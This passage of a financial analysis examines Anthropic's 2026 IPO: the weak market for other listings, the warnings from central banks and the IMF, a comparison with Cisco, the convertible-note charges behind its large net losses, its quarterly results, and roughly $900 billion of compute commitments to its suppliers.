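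Oura blamed market uncertainty but also said that demand was strong, and both can be true. A source told Primack that investors had ordered about five times as many shares as Oura was offering, but many would not pay the top of the price range. The Reuters report *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (Wang, 2026) adds that few orders came from "long-only" investors, the funds that typically hold new shares for a long time.

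Existing shareholders were selling nearly three quarters of the shares in Oura's offering. A company that needs cash may accept a lower price than it hoped for, but shareholders who are cashing out can often wait. Anthropic needed cash, and its existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in its IPO.

Several specialists doubted that the market was to blame. "They always blame it on market conditions," Jay Ritter, director of the University of Florida's IPO Initiative, says in Chittum (2026), *Why Oura really pulled its IPO*. He thinks companies never admit that they expected too much. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was up more than 13% for the year and close to its record.

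Smaller new listings had done much worse than the wider market. 李 cites Bloomberg data on more than 100 companies that had listed in the United States in 2026, excluding giants such as SpaceX and the memory chip maker SK Hynix. By the start of October their weighted average return was about -4%, while the S&P 500 had gained about 12% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 about 20%. The comparison is a little harsh, because the indices had been rising since January, many of the new shares had traded for only a few months, and the data exclude SpaceX, whose shares had risen since its IPO.

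### Interest rates and data centres

The IPO market started the year well, with companies raising about $137 billion in the first half, more than half of it in SpaceX's offering. IPO activity fell in the third quarter, and AP's *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026) gives three reasons from the research firm Renaissance Capital: worries that spending on AI might slow, the Federal Reserve's return to raising interest rates, and a surge in bond yields.

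When interest rates rise, a young company that expects most of its profits in the 2030s loses more value than an established one, even if its business hasn't changed. This is because higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits more than that of near ones. At an interest rate of 4%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $67.60 today. At 5% it is worth $61.40, or 9% less. The same rise takes only 2% off the value of $100 due in two years.

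Worry about AI spending hit companies that supply data centres or the power for them. Holtec, which sells nuclear power equipment, had come to be treated by investors as an AI stock. It had planned to raise $900 million in mid-September but put the offering on hold, officially citing energy costs, trade tensions, wars and inflation. Its founder, Kris Singh, was more direct with the Financial Times, in an extract reproduced by nuclear-news' *Huge nuclear energy initial public offering put on hold amid economic concerns* (2026). He blamed the market's sharp turn against data centres over the previous few weeks and called it "a perfect storm".

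Others followed over the next month. The table combines the accounts of Chittum and Wang.

| Company | Business | Status by 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| Holtec | nuclear power | postponed in September |
| SB Energy | energy, backed by the investment group SoftBank | postponed in September |
| Bamboo Insurance | insurance | postponed in September |
| Amaero | metal powders for manufacturing | postponed in September |
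| Oura | smart rings | postponed on 29 September |
| Switch | data centres | moved to later in 2026 |
| Nscale | AI infrastructure | moved to later in 2026, partly to answer comments from SEC staff |
| AirTrunk REIT | data centre property | pulled or paused |
| Firmus | AI infrastructure, backed by the chip maker Nvidia | pulled or paused |

The listings that did go ahead were not encouraging. Chittum (2026) reports in *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* that shares in Elice Group, a South Korean AI company, fell 32% on their first day, the country's worst debut on record for a company raising more than $100 million. Wang reports instead that Elice shelved its listing, but Chittum's account is probably correct because it is more specific and cites the data firm Dealogic.

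Large AI companies could still raise money. In the week after Holtec's postponement, SoftBank was selling junk bonds (bonds from borrowers with low credit ratings) to pay for its investment in OpenAI, and demand looked healthy. In *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious*, Goswami (2026) concluded that the most direct investments in AI were holding up, while smaller deals further down the supply chain had become fragile.

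### The last technology IPO of the season

Wang wrote that by 22 October the autumn calendar for technology IPOs was "down to just Anthropic". Two days earlier, McIntyre (2026) had gone further in *Anthropic Will Be The Last AI IPO Of 2026, As Industry Collapses*. The claim that the industry was collapsing was an exaggeration, since OpenAI was discussing a $30 billion round at the time. It was also uncertain that Anthropic's IPO would be the year's last, because Switch and Nscale still hoped to list before the end of the year.

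Anthropic went ahead with its listing in conditions that Wang said would normally lead bankers and lawyers to advise a delay. Many large investors thought they couldn't risk missing out, so the company's advisers could expect to sell the shares even if the price was disappointing. One long-time investor told Fortune to expect an IPO at about $1.8 trillion and a valuation of up to $2.4 trillion once trading began. The IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at well below $1.8 trillion.

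"It's a question of price," Ritter told Chittum about the failed IPOs, adding that the companies did not necessarily have bad businesses. Oura would not lower its price enough to sell its shares. Ritter's explanation also fits Anthropic, which found buyers after accepting less than the highest figure discussed in October.

### What the central banks and the IMF warned of

The most prominent warnings in October came from two public institutions that monitor threats to the financial system. Both discussed AI companies in general without singling out Anthropic.

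Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, spoke to the BBC on 1 October, the day Bloomberg reported on Anthropic's plans. Asked whether an AI bubble could burst, he said there could be "some correction of asset prices at some point" (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*), but he did not say when or how large. He argued that investors had priced every AI company as a winner, although past technologies had produced plenty of losers.

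On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic would need revenue of about $420 billion in 2030 to justify a $2 trillion valuation, and OpenAI would need about $294 billion to justify its proposed $1.4 trillion. Together they would need more than $700 billion a year while competing for many of the same customers, and Google, Meta and SpaceX also sell AI. The market might grow that large, but each company's investors would be counting on a big share of it.

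Bailey cited Netscape, which he described as the first leader in internet search before Google. Netscape was best known for its web browser, however, and AOL bought it in 1999, before the dot-com crash, for several times its IPO valuation. Its early shareholders did well, so it is a better example of a company losing its lead than of investors losing money.

The Bank also reported that companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early September, more than twice the total for all of 2025. This figure is more worrying because when a company that has borrowed heavily does badly, the losses can spread beyond its shareholders to banks, insurers and pension funds.

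The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a similar point on 13 October in its twice-yearly report on financial stability. It listed an AI-driven fall in markets as one of three main risks, along with cyberattacks and rising government bond yields. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, on the IMF's blog, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) explain that prices would fall if AI investment or profits disappointed. Borrowing would make the fall worse, because the big cloud companies had taken on more debt and investors had borrowed to buy AI shares.

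The IMF also examined 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies finance one another. It found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, or 68 cents of financing for every dollar of promised sales. If a company receiving the money ran into trouble, its partners could lose expected sales while their investments fell in value, which would also weaken the debt behind the deals.

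The IMF described these as risks and did not forecast a crash. It also acknowledged that the companies at the centre of the AI boom had been profitable so far, which eased the pressure on their valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), a Chinese summary. The world's banks held up overall in the IMF's stress test, but banks with 22% of global banking assets would have fallen short of required capital, up from 18% a year before.

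Investors who discussed Anthropic by name that month mostly argued about its price. Their claim was narrower than Bailey's, because a company can be overpriced without the whole sector being in a bubble.

Warnings of this kind are a poor guide to timing. A year earlier, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) had already called share valuations "stretched" on several measures and said the risk of a sharp correction had increased. Anyone who sold American shares in response missed the gains of 2026. By 26 November 2026, after a turbulent month in the markets, the Bank had seen repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI profits. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but found that trouble in one market had spread little to others.

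### Replies, and the comparison with 2000

The simplest reply to the warnings is that Anthropic had real revenue, about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.1 billion a year earlier. Thousands of businesses were already paying it large sums, whereas many dot-com companies went public with hardly any sales.

Demand for AI also appeared to exceed supply. Anthropic was renting the Colossus data centre for $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX, which also sells AI models. A company would be unlikely to pay a competitor that much if it could easily find the capacity elsewhere. Anthropic's run rate in July had also beaten the company's forecast.

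This reply is weaker for later years. Data centres take time to build, so a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of one in 2029, when many of the projects that companies are now financing will be open. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies misjudged when demand would arrive. They laid fibre-optic cable for growth in internet traffic that came too late to save several of them from bankruptcy.

Comparisons with the dot-com years are usually about share prices. Central Banking's *BoE warns of AI bubble in equity markets* (2025) reports that a Bank of England committee compared stock values with their levels before the dot-com crash. For Anthropic, a closer comparison is Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic and was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Like Anthropic, it had real customers and fast growth.

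In March 2000 Cisco was worth about $550 billion, or 29 times its revenue of $18.9 billion for that financial year. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.3 billion. If the fourth quarter brings $20 billion, in line with the October run rate of $80 billion, the year's total will be about $53 billion. Cisco's valuation counts only existing shares, so Anthropic's should too. The $2 trillion in October's reports comes to about $1.5 trillion on that basis, and the IPO price to $1.1 trillion:

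$1.5 trillion ÷ $53 billion ≈ 28

$1.1 trillion ÷ $53 billion ≈ 21

So the October plan would have valued Anthropic at almost the same multiple of sales as Cisco at the peak of the bubble, and the actual price was about a quarter lower. Cisco's revenue rose by a little over half that year, while Anthropic's was on course to rise more than elevenfold. But Cisco made a profit of $2.7 billion, and Anthropic had an operating loss.

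Cisco is the best counterexample to the argument from revenue. Its sales fell after the crash but recovered within a few years, and it has remained large and profitable. Even so, its shares lost more than 80% of their value and took about 25 years to return to their peak.

Investors were turning companies away in 2026, which suggests much less of a frenzy than in 1999, when the average American IPO rose about 70% on its first day. But a weak IPO market can mean either that investors are being careful or that a boom has begun to end. The number of IPOs fell from more than 400 in 1999 to about 80 in 2001, after the dot-com bubble burst. With the main indices near their records in October, investor caution fitted better as an explanation.

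### Could one IPO drain the market?

The size of Anthropic's IPO also raised the worry that it would draw money away from other shares. The IPO came to $93.5 billion, including the underwriters' option. All the other companies that went public in the first half of the year, excluding SpaceX, had raised at most $62 billion combined.

A fund that keeps little cash has to sell something to buy a new stock. It will probably sell similar shares, because many funds limit how much they hold in one industry, so shares in other technology companies would face the most selling. Nearly all the shares in Anthropic's IPO were new, and when a company issues new shares, the buyers' money also leaves the stock market, at least until the company spends it.

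The pressure could return when the lock-up ends. At the IPO price, the existing shares not sold in the offering were worth about $1 trillion, more than ten times the offering. Most holders won't sell at once, and those who do can put the cash into other shares, so the sales won't necessarily take money out of the market as a whole.

Compared with the whole stock market, $93.5 billion is a small sum. It is about 2% of Nvidia's value, and Nvidia's shares can move that much in a day. But the comparison somewhat understates the strain, because a fall in Nvidia's share price doesn't require anyone to find cash, while Anthropic's buyers had to pay within days.

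There was little direct evidence before the IPO. Two people told Wang that other companies were reluctant to compete with Anthropic for investors' attention and money. This suggests that Anthropic discouraged some rival IPOs, but it does not show that funds were selling shares they already owned. The companies that postponed their IPOs mostly had other reasons, such as interest rates, doubts about data centres or, in Nscale's case, questions from the SEC.

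The market for smaller IPOs weakened in the quarter after SpaceX's June IPO, but Renaissance had three other explanations for that. The S&P 500 was near a record by early October, so if SpaceX drained money from other shares, the effect was too small to see in the index.

The Bank of England's November report supports a broader version of the concern. AI investment increases the demand for capital, and the Bank thought this might be helping to raise interest rates around the world. Higher rates were one reason companies had postponed their IPOs, so the AI boom may have made it harder for them to list. But any such effect would come from the whole industry's spending, and Anthropic's IPO financed only part of that.

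Matt Kennedy, a strategist at Renaissance, expected Anthropic's IPO to help the companies waiting to go public after it. He told Chittum that investors who make money on one IPO tend to put it into the next, and that a deal of this size could support new listings well into 2027. That would require Anthropic's first buyers to make a profit.

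## The accounts and the $80 billion loss

Anthropic's accounts became public in three stages. Reuters described a leaked draft of the prospectus on 28 September 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. In all three, the net loss was many times larger than the operating loss, and headlines often led with the net loss.

### From the leak to the third quarter

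The largest figure in the leaked draft, a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, was already known. Bloomberg had reported it in August, in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran, along with a loss of about $8.3 billion in 2024. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarises what Reuters found in the accounts. Revenue had grown twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion, but running the business cost $12.65 billion, or $2.76 for every dollar of sales. Compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of that, three times as much as in 2024. The operating loss was $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion. The other $34 billion of the net loss was an accounting charge on financing that could later convert into Anthropic shares.

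In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, and its operating loss had shrunk from $2.1 billion to $693 million. Its net loss, however, had grown to $80.748 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, calls it one of the largest half-year losses any company has ever recorded.

The November amendment showed third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, more than in the whole first half, and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the net loss for the quarter as $23.291 billion. Auditors had not yet checked the third-quarter accounts.

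The table gives figures for each quarter. Revenue for the last quarter of 2025 and both dollar figures for the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtracting the other quarters from published totals. The adjusted margin excludes staff pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
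| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | −$1.67 billion | −13% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | +$0.97 billion | 19% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | −$0.57 billion | 15% |

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter, earning $974 million compared with the $559 million it had forecast to investors. It was also a profit under standard accounting, which Rolfes had thought might show a loss.

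Most of the improvement came from a fall in compute spending relative to revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, less than the 56 cents it had projected.

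### How a note becomes a loss

Anthropic's operating loss and net loss moved in opposite directions between 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| Period | Operating loss | Net loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2025 | $8.1 billion | $42 billion | $34 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $0.7 billion | $80.7 billion | $80.1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $23.3 billion | $22.7 billion |

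Nearly all of the difference comes from convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares on terms the company and lender agree at the start. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic lists a convertible note as a debt until it converts. With an ordinary loan, the debt is the sum borrowed plus interest, but the holder of a convertible note will receive shares, so the note is worth roughly as much as those shares. Anthropic re-estimates this value for each set of accounts and has to record any increase as a loss, because it then owes more.

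Take an invented company with 90 million shares worth $10 each. It borrows $100 million through a note that will convert into 10 million shares. At first the note is worth $100 million. A year later, investors buy new shares at $50, and the note is worth

10 million × $50 = $500 million.

The debt has grown by $400 million. If the company had sales of $200 million that year and running costs of $210 million, its results are

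operating loss: $210 million − $200 million = $10 million

net loss: $10 million + $400 million = $410 million.

The company's cash has fallen by about $10 million. It will never pay the other $400 million in cash, because it will settle the debt by issuing shares.

Suppose the company then goes public at $60 a share. It revalues the note one last time, to $600 million, and records another loss of $100 million. The note then converts into 10 million ordinary shares, which removes the debt and adds $600 million to shareholders' equity, the part of the balance sheet that belongs to the owners. The two revaluations had reduced equity by $500 million, so the net increase is $100 million, equal to the cash the lender originally provided.

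The charge still measures a real cost to the other shareholders. If the company had waited a year and sold shares at $50, it could have raised the same $100 million with 2 million shares. It gave up 8 million more than that, worth $400 million at $50 each, which equals the first-year charge. But a fully diluted valuation already includes those shares. An investor who used the full share count and then lowered Anthropic's valuation because of its net loss would be counting the same cost twice.

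*Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the prospectus, attributes $72.4 billion of the loss for the first half of 2026 to revaluing convertible instruments and related contracts, and $8.8 billion to other expenses. Nolan gives the same figure for the revaluation. These two amounts and the operating loss add up to about $1.1 billion more than the net loss, so Anthropic must have had other income of about that size, probably interest on its cash.

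The charge is so large because funding rounds raised Anthropic's valuation from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. The charge for the first nine months reached $94 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $22 billion of that came in the third quarter, even though there was no new funding round. Because Anthropic had no market price, the third-quarter charge rests on an estimate of the company's value at the end of September, when backers and banks were discussing an IPO at $2 trillion.

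OpenAI's accounts for 2025 have the same pattern, with an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Investors who hold such contracts record a gain when the issuer records a charge, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon, for example, raised the value of its investments in private companies by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of Anthropic.

An IPO normally ends these charges. Amazon's notes were already converting into non-voting preferred stock by the spring, and Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares. These carry no votes and generally become ordinary Class A shares when a partner sells them to an outsider, according to the company's *S-1/A-1*. A company does not record a loss when its ordinary shares go up, so a rise in the stock after the listing would not produce another $80 billion charge.

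If any notes converted at the IPO, the fourth-quarter accounts will include a final revaluation at or near the $83 offering price. Anthropic could record a gain if its estimate for the end of September was higher than that.

### Back to an operating loss

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but its operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. The company attributed the increase in costs mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

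The $5.0 billion is better understood as a running cost than as a charge for buying hardware at a premium, which is how *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it. Demand had outgrown the capacity that Anthropic had booked in advance, so the company bought more at short notice. The same capacity would have cost something under a long contract too, so only part of the $5.0 billion was extra. But even if short-term compute cost just 13% more than long-term compute, the extra came to about $570 million, as much as the entire operating loss.

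Removing the donation charge has a bigger effect. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of

$2.0 billion − $0.567 billion ≈ $1.43 billion,

or 8.5% of revenue, almost the same as the 8.4% of the second quarter. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, had suggested a week before the amendment that payments to the company's foundation might push it into a small loss.

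More expensive compute therefore does not explain the swing by itself, but it did hurt. The adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes this largely to the short-term compute. Excluding the donations, the standard margin stayed level because pay in shares seems to have stayed at a little over $1 billion while revenue grew by almost half.

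Rolfes had proposed as a test a quarter with Colossus at full price ($3.75 billion over three months). In that quarter, the adjusted margin lost some of its spring improvement but stayed far above its level at the start of the year.

Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open. It will still need some of the more expensive short-term compute if demand keeps exceeding its forecasts, and will have too much long-term capacity if demand falls short. The donation charge may also recur, but it uses shares rather than cash.

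### The cash

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, after using up $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic rented most of its capacity, so it spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings, which Tully found surprisingly low. That left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Anthropic will need to spend far more as it begins to buy its own chips.

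A company with an operating loss can still take in more cash than it spends. Anthropic paid about $2.2 billion of its staff costs in shares during those six months, which increased the loss but used no cash. Interest probably brought in about $1 billion. Most of the rest may have come from customers paying in advance or Anthropic paying suppliers later.

Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. By 30 June 2026, after two very large funding rounds, it had $131.7 billion, according to Hetzscholdt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives a similar figure of $131 billion, while Tully gives $122 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, found only two companies outside banking with larger reserves, Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

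The amendment lists $146.6 billion of "liquidity" at the end of September, including an unused credit line. If that line is the $15 billion facility Anthropic was arranging that month, cash and investments were about $131.6 billion, almost unchanged over the third quarter.

### Customers who pay by use

About $13.1 billion of the revenue in the first half of 2026, or 80%, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use the models. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this arrangement is weak because many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Revenue could more than double in a single quarter partly because a customer whose programmers start using Claude Code more heavily doesn't have to negotiate a new contract first, but revenue can fall just as easily when customers use the models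 less.

At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. The company has been offering lower token prices to large customers that commit to a minimum spend over several years, which makes its revenue more predictable but somewhat lower.

Anthropic now depends less on its largest customers. Two customers brought in almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, while the top five together brought in about 25% in the first nine months of 2026. Those five still accounted for roughly $8.3 billion, so losing one would noticeably reduce revenue. But Anthropic also had more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in over $1 million in the past year, including about 250 that had each brought in over $10 million. Azhar does not consider the concentration of revenue a major issue.

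Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, while software companies are usually pleased with 120%. Companies calculate this measure in slightly different ways, but the usual method is to divide what the customers of a year ago spend now by what they spent then. Customers who have left count as zero, and new customers are excluded. If last year's customers spent $1 million and the same group now spends $9 million, retention is 900%.

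Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If those customers' total spending had grown ninefold, they would have paid about $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three quarters of that quarter's revenue, and new customers would have paid the other $4.5 billion. The real split may differ, because the ninefold figure may leave out individual subscribers or cover another period.

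Retention of 900% reflects a year in which many businesses went from trying Claude to relying on it, and that rate cannot last. If total revenue keeps growing at 47% a quarter, it will be about 4.7 times as large in a year. Retention would then fall to about 470% even if Anthropic gained no new customers.

### Why growth slowed

Revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% in the previous quarter but close to the 48% growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, when Anthropic was about an eighth of the size. Growth in the first half of 2026 was unusually fast.

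Lower prices explain a little of the slowdown. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, according to the amendment. Without them, growth would have been 52%.

Williams sees two possibilities for the rest. Demand may keep growing exponentially after a slower quarter, or the market for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. Mowshowitz prefers a third explanation, that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a few months. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Azhar's reading of the prospectus gives Mowshowitz's explanation some support. More than 80% of revenue came from models no more than six months old, so the quality of a new release would quickly affect sales.

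October's revenue does not yet show a recovery. Sacra's run rate of $80 billion is about $6.7 billion a month, compared with a monthly average of $5.65 billion in the third quarter. Growth at 47% a quarter would have taken October to about $7.3 billion. One month of data is too little to decide between the explanations, particularly if a new model arrives late in the quarter.

### Steep losses, or already profitable?

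When the draft leaked, some reports mistook the net loss for money spent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, wrote that Anthropic was "burning cash" and had lost $42 billion in 2025. A month later, in an article on the published prospectus, Nolan explained that most of the first-half loss was an accounting charge.

Anthropic's cash balance shows that most of its net losses were not cash. The losses from January 2025 to June 2026 add up to about $123 billion, and the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. If the losses had been cash, it could have had at most about $18 billion left in June 2026, but it had more than $130 billion. Over its lifetime, the company had spent only about $10 billion more than its customers paid it, which is close to its combined operating losses.

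"Steep losses" is still a fair description of 2025 on the operating figures alone. Anthropic spent $2.76 for every dollar of revenue that year, and OpenAI's operating loss was slightly smaller in proportion to its sales. The description no longer fits 2026. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or less than 4 cents per dollar.

Mowshowitz takes the opposite view, writing that "Anthropic is profitable". He cites the positive cash flow and treats the notes as already converted in practice. He is mostly right about the notes, although Anthropic was still revaluing some of these contracts in the third quarter, when it recorded a $22 billion charge. Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on which costs are counted. On an adjusted basis it made about $4.1 billion in nine months, but that figure leaves out pay in shares, which is a cost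 to shareholders because each new share reduces their portion of the company. With that pay included and only the donation charge removed, the profit falls to about $0.7 billion. On the standard measure, Anthropic has had one profitable quarter.

Even the adjusted profit was small relative to Anthropic's valuation. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that the average company in the Nasdaq 100 was worth about 34 times its profit of the past year. Anthropic's adjusted profit before interest and tax was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or $10 billion a year at that rate. At the IPO price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, or 150 times that annual profit.

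A stronger argument for the optimists is that Anthropic could earn much more if it spent less on research. According to Kahn, computing to serve customers cost only $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue, while computing for research and development cost $9.7 billion. These add up to more than the total compute cost implied by Tully's figures, so the $9.7 billion may already include the $2.4 billion. Either way, most of the compute spending went toward future models.

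But that research is a necessary cost of staying in business while more than four fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the past six months. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, its profit would jump for a quarter or two, but then customers who can leave without notice would probably move to a competitor.

Anthropic told investors to expect further losses as it grows. According to the Associated Press, $70 billion of its purchase and lease commitments is due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

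## Compute commitments of $750 billion and more

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised its suppliers about $900 billion, with the last payments due in 2045. The company pays as suppliers deliver the chips, buildings and cloud services, so most of this is not debt yet. But it will owe much of the money even if it lacks customers for the capacity.

### From $475 billion to $900 billion

Published totals ranged from $475 billion to $900 billion within a few weeks, mainly because reporters counted different contracts. The Reuters story on the leaked draft, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, lists commitments involving six partners that add up to $518 billion: $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for chip leases involving Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business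 and more than $20 billion for the chip maker AMD.

Kahn found at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the prospectus of 26 October. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX account for $389.9 billion of that, which leaves about $85 billion for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller companies that rent out AI chips. Several contracts had grown since the draft, but the total is lower than September's because it excludes the Broadcom leases.

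Chip leases brought Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. Parekh had already reported that figure from the draft, with a breakdown that included up to $150 billion for deals Anthropic was still negotiating. The $750 billion figure, the best known in October, therefore probably combined signed contracts with possible ones.

Other readers of the same prospectus arrived at different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower figure in its title, while Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not yet started. Adding the $475 billion of cloud purchases gives $796 billion, close to Mowshowitz's figure.

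Anthropic first published its own total, $895.4 billion for purchase commitments and leases together, on 2 November. The October filing had left that figure blank, according to Rijo, so the increase from $750 billion does not mean that Anthropic signed $145 billion of contracts in a week. Its minimum commitment to Google did rise that week, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, and leases signed since June probably explain much of the remaining difference.

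The amendment of 10 November raised the total again, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The calculations below use $895.4 billion, which is less than 1% lower, because more detail is available for that figure.

The November total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). These payments would bring the total above $1 trillion. Most of them are probably for Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031.

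### The suppliers

The table combines the latest figures for each large supplier. Those for Broadcom and AMD date from the September draft.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | must pay the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | must pay the difference; can cancel only after a serious breach by Amazon |
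| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | only after a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161.2 billion | about five years per lease | only after a default |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale and Lambda | about $85 billion | | some contracts end if the supplier can't find a site |
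| AMD | more than $20 billion | | depends on agreement about price, financing and other terms |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three big cloud companies at $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. Averaged over the length of each contract, that is about $34 billion a year.

Among its smaller contracts, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a company that runs servers for other businesses. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus never names Akamai. Anthropic also has a deal reported at $6.8 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips.

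This still leaves roughly $300 billion of the total unexplained, much of it presumably for data centres and electricity. Anthropic increasingly leases buildings, power and chips directly instead of buying a finished cloud service. For example, it will lease about 401 megawatts of data centre capacity in Kentucky from TeraWulf for 20 years. Some power deals also run for 20 years, about four times as long as the chip leases. These long contracts explain how the payments can stretch to 2045.

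### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX is the largest supplier whose contract Anthropic can end early, and that contract has grown quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Under the terms in a SpaceX filing that month, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. By June the deal covered about 325,000 chips at two sites and would have cost around $45 billion over its full term.

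*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with the ones in Anthropic's October filing. By then, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. One agreement has no exit until January 2027, and the other has none until March 2027. After that, either company can end them on 90 days' notice.

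At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $37 billion a year, more than half of its annualised third-quarter revenue. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that provided about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, more than the $3.75 billion implied by the May price of $1.25 billion a month. Much of the expensive short-term compute in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts therefore probably came from SpaceX.

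The $895.4 billion seems to include only a small part of the SpaceX contract. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts payments on Anthropic's longer-term contracts at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in total that year, which leaves at most $24 billion for SpaceX. That is well short of $37 billion but close to what Anthropic would owe if it gave notice as early as possible. If it keeps the SpaceX capacity until 2029 instead, it could pay about $100 billion more than the published total.

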